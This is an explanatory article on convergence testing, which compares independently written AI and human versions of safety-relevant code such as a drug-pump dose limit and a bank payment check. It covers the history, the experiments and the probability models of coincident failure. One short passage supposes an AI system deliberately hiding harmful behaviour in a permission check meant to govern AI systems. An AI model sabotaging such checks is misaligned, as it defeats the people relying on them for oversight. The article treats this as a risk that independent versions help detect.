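# Convergence testing: comparing independent AI-written and human-written versions of safety-relevant code

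## What convergence testing is and where the idea comes from

Convergence testing is a way of checking software by having several authors write it separately and comparing what the finished programs do. One document states what the module must do. Several AI systems and at least one human programmer each write the whole module from that document without seeing the others' work. A test program then feeds the same inputs, perhaps a million of them, to every program and compares the outputs. The project accepts the module only if the outputs match. If they differ, somebody has to find out why before anything goes into use.

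Suppose a hospital wants a module that guards a drug pump. Its written specification requires the module to refuse any dose that would bring the patient's total over the previous 24 hours above 60 units. Several authors each write a complete program, called a version, from that specification. One author writes "60 or more" instead of "more than 60". This mistake in the code is a fault, and it has no effect until a dose would bring a patient's total to exactly 60. The version then refuses a dose it should allow, and this wrong output is a failure. A second author counts from midnight instead of over the previous 24 hours. A patient who received 40 units at ten in the evening is due another 30 at seven the next morning. The total would be 70, so the module should refuse the dose, but this version allows it. If a third author also counted from midnight, the second and third versions fail on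 the same input, which engineers call a coincident failure.

To recognise a failure, a tester needs an oracle, which is a source of correct outputs such as a trusted reference program or a person who works the case by hand. In their survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues treat the shortage of automatic oracles as a bottleneck, because without one a person has to judge whether each output is right. A computer can generate inputs far faster than anyone can judge the results. Testers can get round this by comparing the outputs of separately written versions. Muehlboeck and Henzinger describe a second program, written from the same informal specification, as an implicit specification of the first. However, a second program is weaker than an oracle. A mismatch shows that at least one version is wrong or that the specification allows both answers, but not which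 of these is true. If every author makes the same mistake, the outputs can still match.

"Convergence testing" is a descriptive name, and most of the relevant engineering literature uses older terms. N-version programming means building several versions from one specification and running them together, usually with a majority vote on the output. Differential testing, also called back-to-back testing, means running several programs on the same input and examining every disagreement. Convergence testing produces versions as in N-version programming, compares them as in differential testing, and adds a rule about acceptance.

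### From human calculators to compilers

The method is older than software. Under the French Republic, Gaspard de Prony directed nearly a hundred clerks, whose job title was "computer", in calculating an enormous set of logarithmic and trigonometric tables. Two or more of them worked out each number separately, and agreement counted as proof that the number was right. Many times, however, Prony found that three or more computers working separately had reached the same wrong result.

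English astronomers had a similar experience with a star catalogue in the early nineteenth century. Two people separately calculated the position of the star χ Cephei and got exactly the same wrong figures. A careful examination of the catalogue missed the error. The astronomer Francis Baily had noticed a discrepancy and suspected a mistake, but when he recalculated the position himself, he at first got the same wrong answer.

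Stories of this kind could be used at the time to argue for Charles Babbage's calculating engines. The historical study *Automatic Computation* says that the case for the engines as the solution to errors in tables was made mainly by Dionysius Lardner's article in the *Edinburgh Review* of July 1834, for which Babbage supplied most of the technical material. This is a reason to be careful about how common such coincidences were, but less of a reason to doubt that they happened.

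Babbage thought agreement could be close to conclusive. In an 1837 passage quoted in *N-Version Programming* (Hanmer, 2009), he proposed arranging a complicated formula for computation in two or more totally distinct ways, with a separate set of cards for each. If the results agreed, one could be "quite secure of the accuracy of them all". This is a stronger check than having a second clerk repeat the same steps, because two different routes are unlikely to produce the same arithmetic error. But both routes start from the same formula, so if it is wrong, both sets of cards will give the same wrong number.

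Hanmer credits Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, with inventing N-version programming in the late 1970s. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) explains that the idea came from hardware, where engineers already installed several copies of a component and took the majority output. Copies protect well against a part that breaks, but not against a mistake in a program, because every copy contains the same mistake and fails on the same input. So Chen and Avizienis called for separate teams to write their own versions from the same requirements document. The largest promised gains depended on failure independence, the assumption that when one version fails on an input, another is neither more nor less likely to fail on it.

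Differential testing began with programs that already existed, so nobody had to commission extra versions. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes work at Digital Equipment Corporation on C compilers, the programs that translate C code into machine instructions. A generator produced random test programs, and the test system gave each one to several rival compilers. A differing result, a crash or an endless loop indicated a possible bug. McKeeman regarded judging the result of a test as the ugliest problem in testing, and he used a great deal of computer time to save human effort. Very few tests on usable software produce a difference, but a machine can run millions, so it still finds enough differences to keep developers busy.

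### Finding faults and hiding them

Both traditions involve running several programs on the same input and comparing the results, so they are easy to confuse, but they treat disagreements in opposite ways.

In the pump example, two of the three versions count from midnight. For the morning dose, those two return "allow" and the third returns "refuse". If all three run inside the pump under a majority vote, the pump delivers the overdose. If the same disagreement appears during development, work stops while someone checks the specification and finds that the outnumbered version was right. Voting helps when the outnumbered version is the faulty one, because the pump gets the right answer at once, with no engineer present. This is useful in an aircraft or a reactor, where nobody can pause to investigate. However, the fault stays in the code, where it can do harm if a second version fails at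 the same time.

Some experimental figures suggest that the rule for deciding when a fault has been detected affects how many faults are found. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reports on a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple nuclear reactor protection program. In a later re-run, the investigators analysed all three programs whenever there was any discrepancy, and they found 31 of 33 distinct faults. Two other experiments counted a fault as detected only if a majority vote exposed it, and they found 18 of 27 faults and 123 of 270. A majority vote misses a fault that two of three versions share, because the faulty pair outvotes the correct version. It also misses faults when all three versions give different wrong answers, because no majority forms.

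Bishop is right to offer this as only a partial explanation of the gap. The programs were different, and the investigators in the re-run also tested again after each round of repairs, which uncovers faults that earlier ones had masked. But the mechanism is plain enough that it probably explains some of the gap.

McKeeman did find a use for majorities in measuring the quality of competing compilers. The method is to run a million tests on them, presume that the majority is right, and count how often each compiler differs. Unlike a vote in service, which settles the question, this vote leads to an investigation, in which an outvoted compiler's developers can fix the bug or prove the majority wrong.

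Convergence testing happens during development. It requires all versions to agree, so a two-to-one split blocks acceptance whichever side is correct. A project could also keep the versions afterwards and run them together, but that is a separate decision with its own drawbacks. Muehlboeck and Henzinger propose something close to this, in which a second program monitors the first at run time. Neither comparing outputs nor voting on them catches a fault that produces the same wrong output in every version.

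### Why the idea has returned

For decades, the obvious objection to N-version programming was its cost. Three versions need roughly three times the programming, and the industries willing to pay for it were those in which a failure could kill many people. Bishop lists railway signalling, Airbus flight controls and nuclear reactor protection. Hanmer's example is a spacecraft that must bring its crew home, on a project with practically unlimited resources. He had left N-version programming out of his 2007 book on fault-tolerant software because an individual or a small team could not decide to use it on their own.

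AI systems have made it easier to obtain many versions of a program. Ron and colleagues had coding agents, which are language models equipped with software to edit files, run code and correct their own work, write programs to a single specification. They made 69 attempts using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Recruiting 69 human programmers for the same exercise would take a lot of work.

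Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, reports producing five versions of a vector drawing application, working alone with an AI coding agent for about 120 to 160 evening hours. He argues that N-version programming lapsed largely because of cost and that AI has removed this objection. His claim covers extra versions used as a layer of differential testing, not voting in service. The hours are estimated from the timestamps of his code changes, and the five versions share a 23,000-line executable specification, so they are less separate than a convergence test requires. The case is still reasonably good evidence that it is now practical for one person to produce several versions of a large program.

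The effort needed for the rest of the work has not fallen as fast. Manual testing across the five versions took the largest share of Hickey's remaining time. Someone must still write the specification and trace each mismatch to its cause. A convergence test also needs a human-written version, which takes as long to write as it always did. This suggests using small modules, for which one person can write an entire version in a reasonable time.

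### Code that needs more than one author

Safety-relevant code, the part of a system that keeps a mistake from causing harm, is often small in this way. The pump module is a limit check, which compares a quantity with a permitted maximum. A permission check determines whether a user or program may read a file or run a command. Shutdown logic determines when a machine must stop. A test scorer marks another program's answers, such as those of an AI model under evaluation, and a fault in the scorer can make an unsafe model look safe.

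Most of these modules produce a definite output, such as allow or refuse, which makes their results easy to compare. Bishop makes this point about railway interlocking, the logic that keeps trains off conflicting routes. Interlocking uses on-or-off values, so it avoids the small numerical differences that can make two correct programs disagree.

A developer who writes such a module is badly placed to be its only checker. If the developer believes that the count restarts at midnight, the test will assume the same, and the code will pass. Having the same developer write the module again does not help much because, as Hanmer observes, one developer cannot produce several versions based on different understandings of the same specification. In the reactor project, the investigators treated their original programs as perfect, but later comparison with newer versions uncovered a fault that the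 original programs shared, caused by an incorrect acceptance test.

An author may also introduce a fault deliberately. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest hide harmful behaviour in code that looks innocent, and an AI system that writes the permission check for AI systems could do the same. If a second author works separately and does not cooperate with the first, the two versions' outputs will differ when a test input triggers the hidden behaviour.

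### Authors who think alike

All this depends on how different the authors are. Keeping them apart prevents copying, which can spread errors. Thirteen sets of logarithmic tables published in London between 1633 and 1822 contained the same six errors because compilers had copied figures from earlier tables. But people working separately can still make the same mistake, as some of Prony's human computers did.

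AI authors may resemble each other because they share training material and have overlapping model lineages. Ron and colleagues list both among the confounders of their experiment, along with the shared specification. Hickey concedes that AI-written versions carry common assumptions from training data and are therefore less independent than the work of separate human teams. Human programmers can also resemble each other, because they learn from common courses and textbooks. The Knight-Leveson experiment of 1986 found that human-written versions failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and Ron and colleagues found the same of AI-written ones. Versions that faithfully follow the same specification will also share its errors, whoever writes them. If the hospital set the maximum at 60 units when it should have been 40, every faithful version will enforce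 60, which Bishop calls "high conformity to the wrong specification".

Suppose one author in ten makes the mistake of counting from midnight. If three authors make that mistake independently, all three will make it one time in a thousand, so a match on the morning dose is strong evidence that the module handles it correctly. If instead they all learned from the same example code, so that either all of them make the mistake or none does, all three will be wrong one time in ten, and the second and third versions add no evidence on this point. Real authors presumably fall between these two cases, and a match is stronger evidence the closer they are to independent.

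## How a convergence test is run and which faults it can show

Suppose a bank wants a module that refuses any payment that would take a customer's daily total over £500. Two AI systems write versions A and B, and a human programmer writes version H. The versions will disagree in several places, even though the requirement fits in one sentence and the only outputs are "allow" and "refuse". The bank's hardest work will be finding out what each disagreement means.

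### Fixing the specification

Every author works from the same text, for example "Refuse any payment that would take the customer's total for the day over the limit." A careful reader will ask which time zone decides when the day ends, and whether a refund lowers the total. Answering such questions before coding starts takes less work than answering them after three authors have written code around their own guesses. It is also safer, because if the authors all guess the same way, their versions will match and nobody will learn that they were guessing.

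In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Before the students began, Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification because an earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute had exposed ambiguities in it. This preparation can save a lot of work. Bishop compares a NASA experiment in which each team asked about 150 questions on average with a later flight-control experiment in which each team asked 11.

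The authors will still have some questions while they write. Knight and Leveson answered questions by email, so that no stray spoken remark could pass on information, and sent the answer to everyone if the question revealed a general flaw. An answer should settle what the module must do and leave the method to the author, since a hint about method makes the versions more alike. Someone must also check that each author acts on a change. In another flight-control experiment that Bishop describes, only two of 93 faults were common faults stemming from the specification, caused by illegible text and a failure to respond to a change.

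### Keeping the authors apart

It is easier to keep authors from talking to each other than to keep them from using the same sources. Knight and Leveson forbade their students to talk to each other but let them use any reference book, and expected some to consult mathematicians. They reasoned that two separate companies might also use the same books. That is fair in an experiment meant to resemble industry, but a project that relies on agreement should still list whatever its authors share, because a match may come from the shared source.

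Ron and colleagues gave each of their coding agents the specification, 15 examples of inputs with their correct outputs, a ready-made function for comparing real numbers and a short directive, but no suggested algorithm or skeleton code. Even these few shared materials could mislead every author at once. If one of the bank's examples wrongly showed a total of exactly £500 as "refuse", all three authors would probably write the check that way, and no number of comparisons between their versions would reveal the error.

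Shared libraries carry the same risk. All three versions might call the same library to calculate when midnight falls, and a fault in that library would then affect all of them. Using different programming languages only partly reduces this risk, since many of their time-zone functions rely on the same public database.

If the programmer of version H accepts code completions from the model that wrote version A, then that model has partly written both versions. The simplest rule is to ban all AI assistance for the programmer, including AI answers in a search engine. If the bank cannot enforce this, it should record which model helped and stop treating H as a purely human version. Each coding agent should likewise work in a separate folder, with no access to the other versions and no memory of earlier sessions on the same task.

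### Screening each version

A small set of tests removes versions that plainly do not work. Knight and Leveson required each program to pass 200 random tests, and Ron and colleagues kept this rule. Of the 21 attempts that Ron and colleagues rejected, 12 did not produce the required program, five crashed immediately and only four gave a wrong output.

A version can pass the screen with a serious fault. One student's program used the *y*-coordinate of the wrong point in a calculation, and it failed 1,297 times in the million tests that followed. A program that fails at that rate has about a 77% chance of passing 200 random tests.

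Knight and Leveson used a different set of 200 tests for each program, because a common set might have filtered out the shared faults they wanted to measure. A bank would want those faults filtered out, so it has a reason to give every version the same tests. But if a shared test has a wrong expected answer, it pushes every author towards the same mistake.

The experimenters also had an oracle, which the bank lacks. Knight and Leveson's was a reference program, the "gold program", that had already gone through several million tests and a detailed code review. A bank with such a program could use it as the module. Without one, a person has to work out the expected answers by hand, which keeps the screening set small.

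### Choosing the inputs

Random generation, the obvious way to produce a million payments, seldom reaches some important cases. If the totals are spread evenly from one penny to £1,000, a total of exactly £500 occurs about ten times in a million. A fault that occurs only with this total and during one particular hour of the day will probably not show up.

Knight and Paul Ammann mapped the inputs that triggered two faults in the missile programs, as reported in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987). They varied two coordinates over a grid and held the other inputs fixed. The grid points were 0.2 apart for one fault and 0.000001 apart for the other, although the coordinates could range from -40 to 40. A test reveals a fault only if its input falls inside the region that triggers it, so random tests are likely to find a large region like the first but can easily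 miss one as small as the second.

This is why a project adds boundary tests. The bank's generator should produce totals of £499.99, £500.00 and £500.01, and combine them with times just before and after midnight, refunds, and days when the clocks change.

A coverage-guided generator records which branches of the code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach a new branch, and varies them to reach others. In a review of testing methods included in Knight's report, Susan Brilliant and Knight point out that there is no assurance that a statement is correct if no test has executed it. When there are several versions, inputs found by covering one can also test the others. If only version A has a branch for refunds of an earlier day's purchase, an input that reaches this branch also tests how B and H handle such a refund. However, if every version omits a case, there is no branch for it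 that a generator could reach.

### Comparing the outputs

Comparing only the "allow" or "refuse" decisions can miss faults. Suppose version A calculates a total of £120 where version B calculates £150. Both allow the payment, so A's mistake stays hidden until a total comes close to the limit. Bishop calls this error masking and notes that some masking will occur in all programs.

Versions are also more likely to agree by accident when the output is yes or no. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, point out that when only two outputs are possible, all wrong answers must match. Their model assumes that versions fail independently. If each of three versions has a 90% chance of being right on some difficult input, all three are right with probability 0.729 and all three are wrong with probability 0.001, so about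 one unanimous answer in 730 is wrong. If there were 1,001 possible outputs, and a wrong version was equally likely to give any of the 1,000 wrong ones, about one unanimous answer in 730 million would be wrong.

In practice, wrong answers cluster, because authors who make the same mistake tend to calculate the same wrong total. McAllister and colleagues accept that this can make a large set of possible outputs behave like a small one. They also prove that, with two possible outputs, agreement among more versions is better evidence only if each version is right more than half the time. On an input that most authors misunderstand, a larger unanimous group is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one.

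The bank should have each version report the total it calculated along with its decision. Knight and Leveson compared 241 values on every test, although only the launch decision mattered in use. Reporting a running total limits design freedom because every version has to calculate one, and Bishop warns that prescribed checkpoints of this sort may reduce the diversity the project is meant to achieve.

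### When correct versions disagree

Computers store most decimal fractions as the nearest available binary fraction, so in ordinary floating-point arithmetic 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than the stored value of 0.3. If the limit were 30 pence, a version that added payments of £0.10 and £0.20 and compared the unrounded sum with the limit would refuse the second payment. A version that rounded the sum to whole pence before comparing would allow it.

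The specification can avoid this problem for money by requiring every version to count in whole pence, where 10 + 20 is exactly 30. Distances, angles and temperatures have no smallest unit, so the problem remains for them. Even the order of addition can change the answer. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 > 0.6 is true, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) > 0.6 is false. Two programmers who added the same three measurements in different orders could get opposite decisions, though most people wouldn't say either had made a mistake.

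Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that when versions make decisions by comparing the results of finite-precision calculations, nothing can guarantee that their decisions will be consistent.

A common response is to add a tolerance, so that the program treats two numbers as equal if they are close enough. This stops many false alarms, but two versions can still disagree at the edge of the tolerance. For example, if anything within 0.001 of the limit counts as equal to it, they can disagree about a value almost exactly 0.001 above the limit.

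Knight and Leveson gave every student in their missile-program experiment a comparison function with a built-in tolerance, because small numerical differences had caused trouble in the earlier experiment. Four of the 27 students compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave different answers in borderline cases, and each of the four programs failed between 71 and 206 of the million tests. Ron and colleagues saw a similar disagreement when AI-written versions measured the complementary angle and the reference program measured the interior one. Knight and Leveson attributed their disagreement to the programmers' limited grasp of numerical analysis, while Ron and colleagues attributed theirs to an ambiguity in the same specification. Both explanations are defensible, so a disagreement may not have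 one obvious cause.

The test program can apply a tolerance too, by ignoring small differences between numerical outputs, but it then misses small faults as well. In the repeat of the reactor project that Bishop describes, comparing the new versions with each other missed two faults, one of which was a calculation error smaller than the permitted tolerance. With yes-or-no outputs, the equivalent is to ignore any disagreement close to the limit. This would be a poor choice for the payment check, because "over the limit" and "at or over the limit" differ only at exactly £500.

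How much a borderline disagreement matters depends on what the code is used for. Bishop notes that a reactor protection system may acceptably shut down or carry on when conditions are right at the threshold, since the only effect is a small delay until conditions change. A disagreement over whether a bank should refuse a customer's payment matters more, because the payment is not checked again.

Some inputs have several right answers for reasons other than arithmetic. When two trains approach the same junction, the signalling system may stop either one and let the other pass. Similarly, if a customer has spent £400 and two payments of £80 arrive together, the bank's module may allow either payment but not both. Pullum's *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications* describes the lack of ways to handle multiple correct results as one limit on the practical use of N-version programming.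 The bank could add a rule to the specification, such as taking the lower transaction number first. Or the test program could check that the allowed payments stay within the limit and that the refused one would have exceeded it. This check leaves the authors freer, but somebody has to write it, and it may itself be wrong.

### Tracing a disagreement

A single fault can produce a thousand mismatches, so the investigator first groups similar ones and reduces each group to the simplest input that still shows the difference. Saving every input matters because some faults don't appear on every call. One of the students' functions sometimes returned whatever was in the computer's memory, so its answer was acceptable on some calls and wrong on others. Running each version several times on a saved input will often reveal such a fault.

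The bank's tests produce three groups of mismatches:

- A customer who has spent £420 tries to pay £80. Versions A and H allow it, and B refuses. The word "over" settles the matter, so B has a boundary error.
- A London customer spends £450 on a Monday evening in July and tries to pay £100 at half past midnight. A and B refuse, because they use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), in which it is still 11.30 on Monday night. H uses local time and allows the payment. Nothing in the specification decides between them.
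- A customer spends £300, gets it all refunded, spends £200 and then tries to pay another £100. A ignores the refund, finds a total of £600 and refuses. B and H subtract it and allow the payment. The specification does not settle this either.

In the midnight case, the two AI-written versions agree with each other and the human-written version differs. If the bank intends the limit to follow the customer's own day, the majority is wrong and the human version is right. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found experimental support for distrusting the majority. They simulated votes among AI-written solutions to 224 programming problems. Groups of three achieved 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, and groups written by a single model achieved less than 30%.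 The researchers also inspected versions by hand and found that those with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault. A mismatch is therefore a reason to examine every version, including those that agree.

Someone responsible for the rule should make the decision, in this case whoever sets the bank's payment limits. An engineer who wrote none of the versions can explain what each one does. It would help to hide how many versions support each answer, and which are AI-written, until the decision is made. An AI system can simplify the failing input, but it would be a poor judge because it may read the sentence the way the AI authors did. Whether to subtract refunds is for the bank to decide, since an engineer can't tell from the code which policy the bank prefers. Subtracting them is better for honest customers, while ignoring them limits a thief who buys and returns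 goods.

### Repairing without copying

Suppose nobody consults the bank about the midnight case. The test coordinator tells the programmer of H that the other two versions refuse this payment, and she changes hers to match, although it was the only one that handled midnight correctly. The change removes the disagreement that pointed to the fault, and the project accepts the module. The three versions now agree, but this isn't evidence that they are correct, because H was changed to match the others.

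To avoid this, the coordinator should send the author the input and the relevant part of the specification, but never another version's output. If the specification was unclear, the bank corrects it and sends the correction to every author. The authors still learn something about each other's work, because each test case they receive shows where somebody disagreed. A match on an input that prompted a repair is therefore weak evidence, so the next run needs new inputs. When the author is an AI system, the bank can also discard the faulty version and have a system that has not yet taken part write a new one from the corrected specification.

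Repair also changes the mix of faults that remain, because it removes only those that caused a mismatch. About half of the faults in the missile programs involved two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that shared faults are more likely to survive debugging and testing.

The disagreements from the first run are therefore worth keeping. Two of the three authors took "midnight" to mean midnight UTC. If that proportion held for authors in general and they chose independently, all three would choose UTC about 30% of the time, and the test would show no disagreement. Three authors are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the bank should treat the case as a near miss and look for other sentences that are as open to interpretation.

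### When to stop

After the repairs, the versions agree on a million new inputs. If they disagree on a fraction *d* of all inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in *n* random tests is (1 − *d*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*dn*). This chance falls to 5% when *dn* is about 3, so the bank can say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 3/*n*, or 3 in a million when *n* is 1,000,000.

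Whether the bound on disagreements is low enough depends on how often the module runs. Knight and Leveson estimated that their million tests represented about twenty years of service, because each test stood for an unusual radar event that might occur once every ten minutes. With the same test result, a bank that handles a million payments a day could still face up to three disagreements a day. It would need about 1.1 billion tests to lower the bound to one a year.

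The calculation holds only for inputs drawn at random from the kinds of payment the bank will receive. Boundary and coverage-guided tests are good at finding faults, but they do not count towards *n*. The count also starts again after every repair. Repeated attempts weaken the result. If each repaired set still disagreed on 3 inputs in a million, each run would have a 5% chance of missing the disagreement, and the chance of at least one clean run in ten would be about 40%.

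Most importantly, the bound applies to disagreement, not error. If all three versions wrongly use UTC, tests at midnight will show no disagreement, however many are run.

### Faults exposed and faults missed

| Fault | Example in the payment check | Result of comparing versions |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One version adds the last payment twice | Exposed, soonest if versions report their totals |
| Omitted case | One version ignores refunds that it should subtract | Exposed if the tests include refunds |
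| Boundary error | One version refuses a total of exactly £500 | Exposed if a test lands on the limit |
| Compiler fault | A compiler mistranslates the comparison in one version | Exposed if another version uses a different compiler |
| Two readings of one sentence | Versions use different time zones for "day" | Exposed by payments near midnight |
| Missing requirement | The specification does not mention payments arriving at once | Missed if every author overlooks the case |
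| Shared misreading | Every version uses UTC where the bank meant local time | Missed |
| Shared library | Every version calls a library with the wrong date for a clock change | Missed |
| Untested input | Versions differ only on a 25-hour day, and no test includes one | Missed |
| Property not visible in the output | One version writes customers' card numbers to a log | Missed |

All the authors might fail to handle simultaneous payments, for example. A customer has spent £400, and two payments of £80 arrive at the same instant. A simple version reads the total for each payment before recording the other. It calculates a new total of £480 both times and allows both payments, bringing the customer's spending to £560. If every author wrote the check this way, the versions would match. A test program that sends one payment at a time would never create this situation.

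Comparison testing can still reveal some shared faults. Brilliant and Knight considered dismissing the method as worthless or worse because of such faults, but changed their minds after examining the missile programs. Two faults very rarely caused exactly the same failures. Much more often, they coincided on some inputs and caused separate failures on others. For example, more than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. Comparing those two programs would have produced 194 mismatches, any of which could have led an investigator to the fault in both.

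That is probably the best argument for running a very large number of tests, but it depends on authors putting the same mistake into different code. AI authors may do this less often, since Ron and colleagues found many pairs of AI-written versions that failed on exactly the same inputs. If the wrong outputs of such a pair also match, more tests will not reveal a difference between the two versions.

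## Why independent authors can fail on the same inputs: the probability models

If a version of the bank's payment check gives a wrong answer on one payment in 200, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.005. A demand is an input that arrives in actual use. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that a version that fails on some input will fail on it again until someone removes the fault. Failure is a matter of probability because nobody knows which inputs will arrive. The inputs on which a version fails form its failure set, and its PFD is the probability that the next input belongs to that set.

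Two separately written versions, each with a PFD of *p*, fail together with probability *p*² only if their failures are independent. For a PFD of 0.005, that would be one payment in 40,000, and a third version would make it one in 8 million, so a project could build an excellent check out of mediocre versions. But keeping the authors apart does not make the failures independent. If some inputs are hard for everybody, an input that one version fails on is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too.

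### Two authors of the same kind

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They considered all the programmers who might write the module. For each input *x*, the difficulty function θ(*x*) is the proportion of these programmers whose version would fail on *x*. The project picks its authors at random from this population, and no choice affects another. This is how the model defines independent development, and no real project could separate its authors more completely.

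On any given input *x*, one author's version fails with probability θ(*x*). Since the project picked the authors independently, the two versions fail independently on that input, and the probability that both fail is θ(*x*)².

In use, the input varies. Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives E[θ] as the PFD of a single version and E[θ²] as the probability that both fail. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so Var(θ) = E[θ²] − E[θ]². Rearranging gives the Eckhardt-Lee result:

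P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The term E[θ]² is the naive *p*². The variance is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, and the average pair fails together more often than independence predicts.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins, tossed under one of two conditions chosen at random. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under the other, so each lands tails half the time overall. If the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses, but the true figure is (0.16 + 0.36)/2, or 26%. The difference arises because both coins are tossed under the same condition, not because one affects the other.

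The gap is small for the coins because 40% and 60% are close. Difficulty can vary far more in software. Suppose 1% of the bank's payments are hard cases, such as payments close to midnight, and half of all authors get them wrong. On the other 99%, one author in 10,000 fails.

- A single version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.0051.
- Independence predicts that a pair fails together with probability 0.0051², or about 0.000026.
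- The model gives 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.0001², or about 0.0025.

The true probability that both versions fail on the same payment is about 96 times what it would be if their failures were independent. Once one version has failed, the other has a 49% chance of failing too. A second version therefore only halves the risk, and a third only halves it again, to about 1 in 800, compared with about 1 in 7.5 million under independence.

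A low average failure rate does not remove the gap, because the gap depends on how much difficulty varies between payments. If every payment had a difficulty of 0.0051, each version would be just as unreliable as before, but the failures would be independent. The gap arises because failures are concentrated in a few hard inputs, as one would expect of competent authors, who get the ordinary cases right.

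The effect also occurs when inputs are less hard than those in the example. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on difficulty, so they tried distributions they thought reasonable. In one of these, about 99% of inputs cause no programmer to fail, and the rest cause at most 10% of programmers to fail. A majority vote of five versions then fails about a hundred times less often than one version, but would fail more than 100,000 times less often if failures were independent. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion takes 17 versions, instead of the five that would be enough under independence.

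On inputs where more than half of the authors fail, adding versions to a majority vote makes the result more likely to be wrong. McAllister and colleagues proved that unanimous agreement on a yes-or-no output also becomes less reliable as versions are added. If 60% of authors fail on an input (θ = 0.6), two matching versions are 2.25 times as likely to be wrong as right, and three matching versions are about 3.4 times as likely.

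All these figures are averages over the pairs a project might have obtained. A particular pair may have failure sets that do not overlap at all, and this would not refute the model. A project with only one pair therefore cannot be sure whether its own figure is better or worse than the average.

### Difficulty that comes from the specification

Bishop shows that error masking, which comes from the program's logic, can make independent versions fail on the same inputs, just as difficulty for their authors can. Suppose a file server grants a request if any one of several rules allows it, and nine in ten requests qualify under rules that every version handles correctly. A fault in the remaining rule, in any version, can change the outcome only for the other tenth. Bishop compares masking to a shutter that opens for two versions at once because the same input controls it.

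Suppose two versions make errors in that rule independently, at rates *a* and *b*, and the shutter is open for a fraction *s* of requests. The versions visibly fail at rates *as* and *bs*, and they visibly fail together at rate *abs*. If their visible failures were independent, the joint rate would be *abs*², so the actual rate is 1/*s* times that. When the shutter is open for a tenth of requests, joint failures are ten times as common as they would be under independence.

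Having each version report the result of every rule would help here, just as reporting totals helps with the payment check. Choosing more varied authors would not help, because the rules come from the specification.

### Two authors of different kinds

Eckhardt and Lee drew both authors from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed versions to come from different development methods, each with its own difficulty function. Call these θA and θB. On a given input *x*, both versions fail with probability θA(*x*) × θB(*x*). Averaging over inputs gives:

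P(both fail) = E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one kind of author tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. It can be negative only when the two kinds differ, because when they are the same it becomes the variance in the Eckhardt-Lee result, which cannot fall below zero.

In the bank example, suppose instead that AI authors fail half the time on one 1% of payments, human authors fail half the time on a different 1%, and both fail one time in 10,000 everywhere else. Each kind still has a PFD of about 0.0051. Payments that are hard for one kind of author are now easy for the other, so the probability that both versions fail is 2 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.0001, plus a tiny amount for payments that are easy for both. The total is about 0.000001, which is roughly 26 times lower than the independence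 figure and 2,500 times lower than the figure for two authors of the same kind.

This is the theoretical case for pairing human and AI authors. It only requires that humans find different inputs hard than AI systems do, not that they write better code. If a project already has two AI-written versions, adding a third reduces the chance that all of them fail from 0.0025 to 0.00125. Adding a human-written version instead reduces it to about 0.00000025.

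The weakest assumption is that no payment is hard for both human and AI authors. The table shows how the results for the human-AI pair change if some are hard for both.

| Share of hard payments in common | Probability that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000001 | about 1/26 |
| 1% | 0.000026 | equal |
| 10% | 0.00025 | about 10 times |
| 50% | 0.00125 | about 48 times |
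| All | 0.0025 | about 96 times |

Scattering each kind's hard payments at random would give an overlap of 1%, which is why that overlap reproduces independence. With any larger overlap, the pair does worse than independent. But a pair with a 10% overlap still fails together only a tenth as often as two authors of the same kind. So it seems reasonable to expect a benefit from mixing kinds of author, but not to multiply their PFDs to get the pair's.

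Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, think the covariance is probably not negative in practice. Individual faults, however, can be negatively dependent. In a follow-up to the reactor project with teams in three countries, investigators switched known faults on and off and measured how often each pair caused failures together. According to Bishop, the results ranged from far above to far below the figure expected under independence. In the strongly negative cases, one program's fault always produced a 1 and the other's always a 0, so one program was right whenever the other was wrong. These results concern particular faults, and it would take much more evidence to show that inputs hard for one population of authors tend to be easy for another.

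A mixed pair is never worse than the average of the two same-kind pairs, whatever the overlap. This is because (θA − θB)² is never negative, so θA × θB is never more than the average of θA² and θB². Littlewood and Miller proved that if two AI authors and two human authors would make equally reliable pairs, one of each will do at least as well.

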